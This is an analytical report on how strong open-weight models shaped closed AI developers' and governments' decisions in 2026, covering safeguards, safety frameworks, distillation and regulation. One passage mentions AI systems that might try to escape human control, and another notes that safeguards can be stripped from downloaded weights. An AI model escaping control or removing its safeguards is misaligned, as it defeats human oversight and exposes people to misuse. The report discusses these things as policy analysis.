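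Mythos was dangerous enough in itself to explain why Anthropic restricted it at all. Even if no open model had been close to matching it, a careful developer would have hesitated to sell a tool that could break into company networks. The expectation that equally capable models without safeguards would arrive better explains Anthropic's timetable and its hurry to give more defenders access.

Money may also have played a part. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have lost tens of billions of dollars on models that open developers then distil and turn into a commodity. A developer that withholds its best model from the public also stops imitators from training on its outputs. Vetting also limits demand, which helps when computing power is scarce. These motives are compatible, and the restriction would have looked much the same under any of them.

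### What safeguards achieve once an open equal exists

When a closed model refuses to help attackers, they may switch to an equally capable model if they can download one. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but argues that restricting access won't keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors and may favour large AI companies. It also points out that professionals need open models for legitimate purposes, including authorised security testing and the analysis of sensitive data. A strict filter on a closed model can therefore turn away paying customers while attackers use other models.

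The reply is that a leading model adds most of its risk in the months before an open equal exists. Suppose a closed model's safeguards prevent 20 attacks a month. After five months an equal open model appears, and from then on 80% of the attackers whom the safeguards block switch to it and succeed. Over the first year the safeguards prevent:

- 20 × 5 = 100 attacks before the open model appears
- 4 × 7 = 28 attacks afterwards

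Nearly four-fifths of the benefit comes in the first five months. If only half the blocked attackers switch, the safeguards prevent 70 more attacks after the open model appears, instead of 28. The share that switches depends on how easy the open model is to use. An attacker needs neither a server nor much skill if a company sells access to an open model that refuses nothing, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, which refused nothing in the UK institute's tests.

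Open models have usually caught up only with older closed models, so the developers of closed models still have a reason to withhold the weights of their newest ones.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* discusses AI systems that might try to escape human control. If the leading closed systems are safe and an open model is not, a lead of about six months would let the safe systems warn people and help them prepare. The essay describes human misuse as more troubling, and the same lead may not be enough to prepare for it.

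A few months can be enough to repair software, but Amodei worries that biology is different. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while building a defence takes years even in the best case. If the defence takes three years, a five-month lead covers about a seventh of that time. Safeguards on closed models would still prevent some attacks during those months, but society would not be ready when the open model was released. Amodei therefore wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed. Anthropic would benefit if the tests delayed its rivals, but its own models would also have to pass them.

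### Clauses about less careful rivals

All three companies have written rules for testing dangerous capabilities and have considered what to do if a competitor is less careful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development.

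In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system with weaker protection, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". Before doing so, it would have to meet four conditions:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have in fact changed
- acknowledge the adjustment in public
- judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
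- keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew criticism as soon as it appeared. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

If the last condition refers to the rival's safeguards, as it presumably does, open weights make it very easy to meet. Anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so almost any filter on a closed one is more protective. The condition about overall risk is therefore the one that actually constrains OpenAI. Like Moonshot's rule for K3.1 Pro, OpenAI's rule lets the least careful developer influence what the others may release, but it has the advantage of a public announcement, which lets outsiders object.

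Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision in its 2024 and 2025 versions. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that it would then add little to the danger. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to regulate. In early 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its prospectus makes the same distinction. Mowshowitz reads it as meaning that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but will adopt the other measures it calls "Pacing the Frontier" only if the rest of the industry does too.

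The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was the least specific of the three. Under it, Google's adoption of the measures could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It included neither a list of conditions, as OpenAI's did, nor a promise to seek regulation, as Anthropic's did. That leaves Google more room to change course and gives outsiders less to check.

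As of early December 2026, none of the three companies appears to have announced that it was using such a provision. For OpenAI, this is fairly good evidence that it has not, because its conditions require an announcement. The circumstances the provision covers have arguably arisen, though. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks in the UK institute's hacking tests, and DeepSeek and Mistral, two of the three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's safety grading, publish their weights. Anthropic's reduction in interventions looks like a step such a provision would permit, but the company attributed it to customers' complaints.

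### Measures against distillation

Closed developers also try to stop other companies from training models on their outputs. Their terms of use forbid customers from building competing models this way, and they close the accounts of customers they catch doing it. Many of their models also show a summary of their reasoning instead of the full text, because an imitator could learn more from the full reasoning. OpenAI has done this since it launched o1-preview in September 2024, when it named competitive advantage as one of its reasons. DeepSeek-R1 came out four months later, so the practice began as a precaution against imitators in general.

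Anthropic has disclosed the most about the scale of the problem. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot allegedly collected 3.4 million of these, about a fifth. The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could easily pass for a busy programmer's usage. This helps explain why Anthropic can often identify such accounts only after they have collected a lot, as TNW (2026) reported Amodei admitting. The figures are Anthropic's own and cover only what it detected.

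The companies publicly disagree about how to treat distillation. OpenAI and Google signed the July letter, which defends distillation as a widely used way to improve and test models, a position that surprised Willison. The signatories ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. A developer does nothing wrong by distilling its own large model into a cheaper one, and a general ban would affect the signatories too. Amodei also favors targeted legal and commercial rules, but he puts more weight on stopping large distillation operations, which he says can bring China's best models "within a few months" of America's.

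Judging by Amodei's account, Anthropic would probably fight distillation just as hard if the imitators kept their weights closed. He considers the open weights far less relevant than the backing of an authoritarian government that wants to overtake the US. A closed Chinese model trained on Claude's answers would also compete for customers. But publishing the weights makes each successful copy more damaging to the original developer, since any number of hosts can then sell it and nobody can withdraw it. Open weights therefore strengthen the case for fighting distillation, though they weren't the original reason for it.

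### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. The company has a legal duty to be accurate in it, but listing a risk there doesn't show that the risk changed a decision. Lawyers include almost anything that might later lead to a lawsuit, and Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300.

The disclosures closest to open weights concern copying. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, reports that Anthropic tells investors that outsiders have tried to distil, extract or reverse-engineer its models, including through systematic queries, and may continue. It gives these consequences:

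- its models may stand out less from others
- competitors may launch similar products at lower cost
- copies may have the same abilities without Anthropic's safety controls.

Anthropic also warns that stricter regulation in the West could let competitors elsewhere develop and sell products faster. Zhou lists seven groups of disclosures related to China, and none treats open-weight models as a separate risk. This matches Amodei's July essay, in which copying matters more than whether the copy is open. A downloadable copy would still make the last two consequences worse.

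The prospectus also contains evidence about investment. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. He says the core of the business plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. These commitments suggest that Anthropic does not think open followers have made leadership worthless. However, it may have signed many of the contracts before K3, and it could not easily withdraw from them now.

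### Which decisions open weights changed

Nobody at these companies has discussed a 2026 decision as candidly as Altman spoke before gpt-oss was released, so the table relies mostly on timing and on how well other explanations fit.

| Decision | Date | Effect of open weights | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google sign the letter on open weights | July 2026 | changed | K3's debut triggered the letter |
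| OpenAI halves the price of its Sol models | by October 2026 | not shown | the timing fits, but so do competition with Anthropic and lower running costs |
| Anthropic keeps Fable 5 at $50 | after July 2026 | not shown | the price held although K3 was close |
| Anthropic reduces interventions by its safeguards | September 2026 | not shown | customers had complained, and OpenAI moved the other way |
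| OpenAI and Anthropic release models more often | since 2025 | not shown | the faster pace began before K3 |
| Anthropic limits Mythos to vetted organisations | since April 2026 | partly | the danger prompted the limit, and the expected arrival of unguarded equals shaped the timetable |
| A developer relaxes its rules because of a careless rival | none announced | not shown | OpenAI's conditions require a public announcement |
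| Closed developers act against distillation | since 2024 | partly | closed imitators are a threat too, but open weights make each copy more costly |
| Anthropic commits about $800 billion to computing | by October 2026 | not shown | no sign that close followers reduced its spending |

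## Government measures that change the options

A government can take an option away from developers or make it more attractive. In 2026 the United States, China and the European Union each did some of both for open-weight models, though much of what they announced is not yet binding.

| Measure | Date | Status | Decisions it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | since August 2025 | law | publishing, safeguards, building on others' models |
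| Withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | restriction, since lifted | guarding access |
| US testing before release | June and August 2026 | executive order, voluntary for developers | timing of releases |
| White House accusations against Moonshot | July 2026 | statement | guarding access |
| Industry letter on open weights | July 2026 | statement | publishing |
| US ban on Chinese open models | summer 2026 | proposal, not adopted | prices, building on others' models, investment |
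| US order on DeepSeek | dated July, published October 2026 | binding on civilian agencies | building on others' models |
| Chinese export controls on AI | October 2026 | proposal, with a registration duty already in force | publishing |

### The June withdrawal and the value of a fallback

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 but had to withdraw it and Mythos 5 that month on security grounds. By 4 August, The Wall Street Journal was describing the ban on Fable as over, so customers were without the model for less than eight weeks.

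A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep using it when a developer has to withdraw its product. Suppose a company loses $50,000 for every week without its AI model and expects a four-week withdrawal once every five years. Its average loss is $40,000 a year, which hardly justifies spending $100,000 to prepare and test a replacement. If it lost $500,000 a week, its average loss would be $400,000 a year, and preparing a replacement would be worthwhile.

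A contract with a second closed developer gives much the same protection as an open-weight replacement and takes less work, unless a government restricts several closed developers at once. American developers can also lose particular customers. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, a federal appeals court backed the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain.

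It is unclear whether many customers treated open weights as insurance after June. Those who did would have set up an open model while still paying for a closed one. Half the developers in Mozilla's survey used both kinds, but they might have done so to send easy tasks to cheaper models. Kimi K3 went on sale in mid-July, so any later rise in the use of open models could be due to its quality. The insurance argument is plausible, but the evidence for it so far comes mostly from companies with a commercial interest in it.

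### Testing before release

In June, President Trump signed an executive order that allows the government to examine certain models during the 30 days before their release (Xinhua, *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026). On 4 August, officials explained the review framework to the leading AI companies. It covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026). Submitting models is voluntary, but executives thought refusing would be risky. OpenAI had delayed its newest models until the framework was ready.

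A 30-day wait is long compared with the lead of the best closed models. Assuming Moonshot makes progress independently, delaying each closed model by 30 days would have cut K3's lag at release from 95 days to 65, and K3.1 Pro's from 64 to 34. The wait reduces the lead less if the government tests a model while its developer is still finishing its own tests, or if followers learn from the model's outputs, because they have to wait for the release too.

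The exemption for open models is odd as a safety measure, because testing before release is more useful when the developer can't withdraw a faulty model afterward. The exemption makes more sense if officials assume that American open models are well behind. Xinhua reports that open models that make a leap in ability may have to undergo review later, which supports this interpretation. Until then, the framework gives American developers a small extra reason to publish their models. It does not cover Chinese models.

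### The accusations against Moonshot

On 22 July, six days after K3 went on sale, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios claimed on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House*). The US bars the sale of these chips to Chinese companies. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*).

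Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 was trained on Fable's outputs, and researchers disagreed about whether there had been time to do so, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). K3 was released only 37 days after Fable 5, which was unavailable for part of that period. This is too short for a complete training run of K3's size, so Fable's outputs could have affected only the last stages of training.

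In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) repeated the accusation in a joint advisory. They wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, but gave no amount. They also named DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

The advisory deserves more weight than a social media post, but some of its details are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, though the dates still don't fit. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published under a licence that lets anyone use it.

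Neither the post nor the advisory imposes a penalty, but the advisory recommends that American developers watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers could harm a customer whom the developer wrongly suspects, because the customer would receive worse answers without knowing it.

### The industry letter and the debate over a ban

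By 20 July officials were again discussing how to keep American companies from using Chinese models. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing an Axios report, describes a mix of regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings. In 2025 the Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List. The list restricts what Americans may export to a company, so it would only indirectly affect their use of models they had already downloaded.

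On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies published an open letter against early restrictions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among them (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). The list grew to 32 signatories the same day, including OpenAI (Xinhua, 2026, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*). Google also signed, but Anthropic did not.

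The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because nobody can recall a published model and modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Many signatories also profit from open models. Nvidia, Dell and Cisco sell equipment to run them on, and Microsoft rents out computing power.

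The letter's signatories opposed broader restrictions than officials were considering. They argued that restrictions would drive more users to Chinese systems, which is a good objection to limiting American open-weight models but not to banning Chinese ones.

Such a ban could have been worth a lot to closed developers. In the earlier example of a $100 task, a ban that left customers with an open model that succeeds 60% of the time instead of 70% would raise the most a developer could charge for the closed model from $13 to $23. The higher price would also make a short lead more profitable, which gives closed developers more reason to invest in gaining one.

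The White House was still considering a ban on 28 August, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026), but none followed. The administration didn't single out open weights for support either. Its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security leaves them out (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

### The order on DeepSeek

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) excluded the Chinese developer DeepSeek from part of the market by ordering federal civilian agencies to stop buying its products and remove those they already use. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the official notice at length, dates the order to 24 July and its publication to 20 October. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

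The legal basis is a 2018 act on the security of federal supply chains. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that a council of agencies investigates a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. The Department of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defence agencies, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies.

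An agency can ask for an exception within 60 days of the order's issuance. If the 60 days run from 24 July, the deadline was 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order; if they run from publication, it is 19 December. The notice doesn't make clear which date applies.

The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". It is hard to tell how far this reaches, because DeepSeek's weights and methods turn up in many other products. A literal reading gives roughly these answers:

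| Product | Is it covered? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app or paid service | yes |
| DeepSeek's weights on an American company's servers | almost certainly |
| An American product fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights | probably |
| A small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers | probably, since DeepSeek published it |
| Kimi K3, which uses an attention design from DeepSeek | unclear |
| Software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help | unclear |

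The stated reasons would support a narrower order. DHS is mainly worried that DeepSeek collects personal data and that prompts end up on servers in China, where the authorities could read them. Neither happens when an agency runs the weights on its own machines. The only listed risk that clearly applies there is that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, considers third-party products the hardest part of the order to enforce. An agency could easily overlook DeepSeek's weights in a product it buys, as Cursor's undisclosed use of Kimi showed. A careful government supplier will therefore avoid DeepSeek in the products it sells to agencies, and perhaps in its private business too, since maintaining two versions of a product costs money. That makes an American base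 model such as Ergo or Beam more attractive, even if it is somewhat weaker.

### China's proposed export controls

China's government could restrict the supply of open weights much more than the US can, because most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers. In July, officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters.

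China has proposed adding AI technologies to its official catalogue of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) counts 14 additions to the prohibited section and 26 to the restricted one across all fields. A developer would need approval before deploying a model abroad if the model contained restricted technology. Foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or a paid service. Consultation closed on 15 November, but companies have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement.

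How the controls apply to open releases is disputed. The ministry said that technology already public through open-source releases would fall outside the controls, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The first statement could mean that publishing a model automatically exempts it, or that the first publication is an export that needs a licence and only later copies are exempt. The second interpretation is more likely, because simplified licensing would have little purpose if publication were enough for an exemption.

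Early practice suggests that the procedure is light. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that on 22 October, six days after the duty began, an account linked to China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on sale the next day and took only one day longer to publish the weights than it had with K3, so the proposal did not visibly slow it down. The final rules could still be stricter.

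Together, the Chinese and American measures are bad for American customers. DHS worries most about prompts sent to servers in China, and Beijing would leave that kind of access unrestricted. Customers who run the weights themselves keep their prompts out of China, but Beijing wants more control over transfers of weights.

### How the EU AI Act treats the largest models

The EU's AI Act contains a narrow exemption for open models. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on their models. Article 53 exempts developers from both duties if they publish the weights, describe the architecture and use a free and open-source licence. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

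The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although a developer can contest this and the European Commission can designate smaller models. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, though protecting against theft has little point once anyone can download the weights.

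The earlier rule of six operations per active parameter per token allows a rough check:

- Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and is well over the threshold.
- Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴, as calculated earlier, and is well under it.
- Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, passes the threshold if Moonshot used more than 16 trillion tokens, barely more than the 15.5 trillion it used for K2.

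K2 is a better model than Llama, but of the two, only Llama is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Mixture-of-experts models like K2 need less computation for the same ability, so they are more capable by the time they reach a fixed computation threshold. K3 is large enough that it probably exceeds the threshold anyway.

Moonshot's licence may disqualify K3 from the open-source exemption even if the model's size does not. The Commission said in its July 2025 guidelines that a licence is not free and open-source if it restricts use above a certain scale or requires a separate commercial agreement. The K3 and Muse Spark Open licences both require some large companies to sign such agreements. A developer that wants the exemption would have to give up the income from these agreements.

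Companies that build on open weights can also take on duties. Under the same guidelines, a company becomes the developer of a new model if it adds more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Composer 2, Cursor added about three times the computation used to train its base model. If the base model used at least as much computation as K2, the total for Composer 2 is at least about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly above the threshold for systemic risk. Most companies that fine-tune a model add far too little computation to be affected.

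Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model off the European market. Such an order would work against a closed service. It could also stop official distributors and established hosts from offering an open-weight model, but it could not stop people who already have a copy from using it.

### Whether rules follow strength or limit it

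*Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) relays an Axios report that parts of the US administration had tried to impose de facto bans before K3's launch. The launch gave them a new occasion, and within eight days Washington had revived the idea of a ban, the White House had accused Moonshot, and the industry had organised against restrictions. The timing of these events in July suggests that strong open models cause new rules, but the earlier attempts weaken that evidence.

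K3 had less influence on the binding rules. The EU adopted its Act in 2024, before DeepSeek-R1. The DHS order is dated 24 July, only eight days after K3 went on sale, and the 2018 act normally gives a supplier 30 days to object to a recommendation, so the case against DeepSeek probably began before K3 appeared. DHS acted because of where DeepSeek is and what its software might do with data, and the EU's main test is the amount of computation, so neither rule depends on how well a model performs.

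A stronger argument is that government rules will determine how much the strength of open models matters, especially if China licenses them slowly. A 90-day review would have moved the release of K3.1 Pro's weights from 4 November 2026 to 2 February 2027 and raised its lag from 64 days to 154. Copies already in circulation would remain, but leading models lose their share of revenue so quickly that controlling new releases is enough to weaken the competition considerably.

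An American ban would have less effect now than in July, when it would have left American companies without any open model close to K3. They can now use Muse Spark Open, Beam and Ergo, which are weaker than K3.1 Pro but would still limit what a closed developer could charge.
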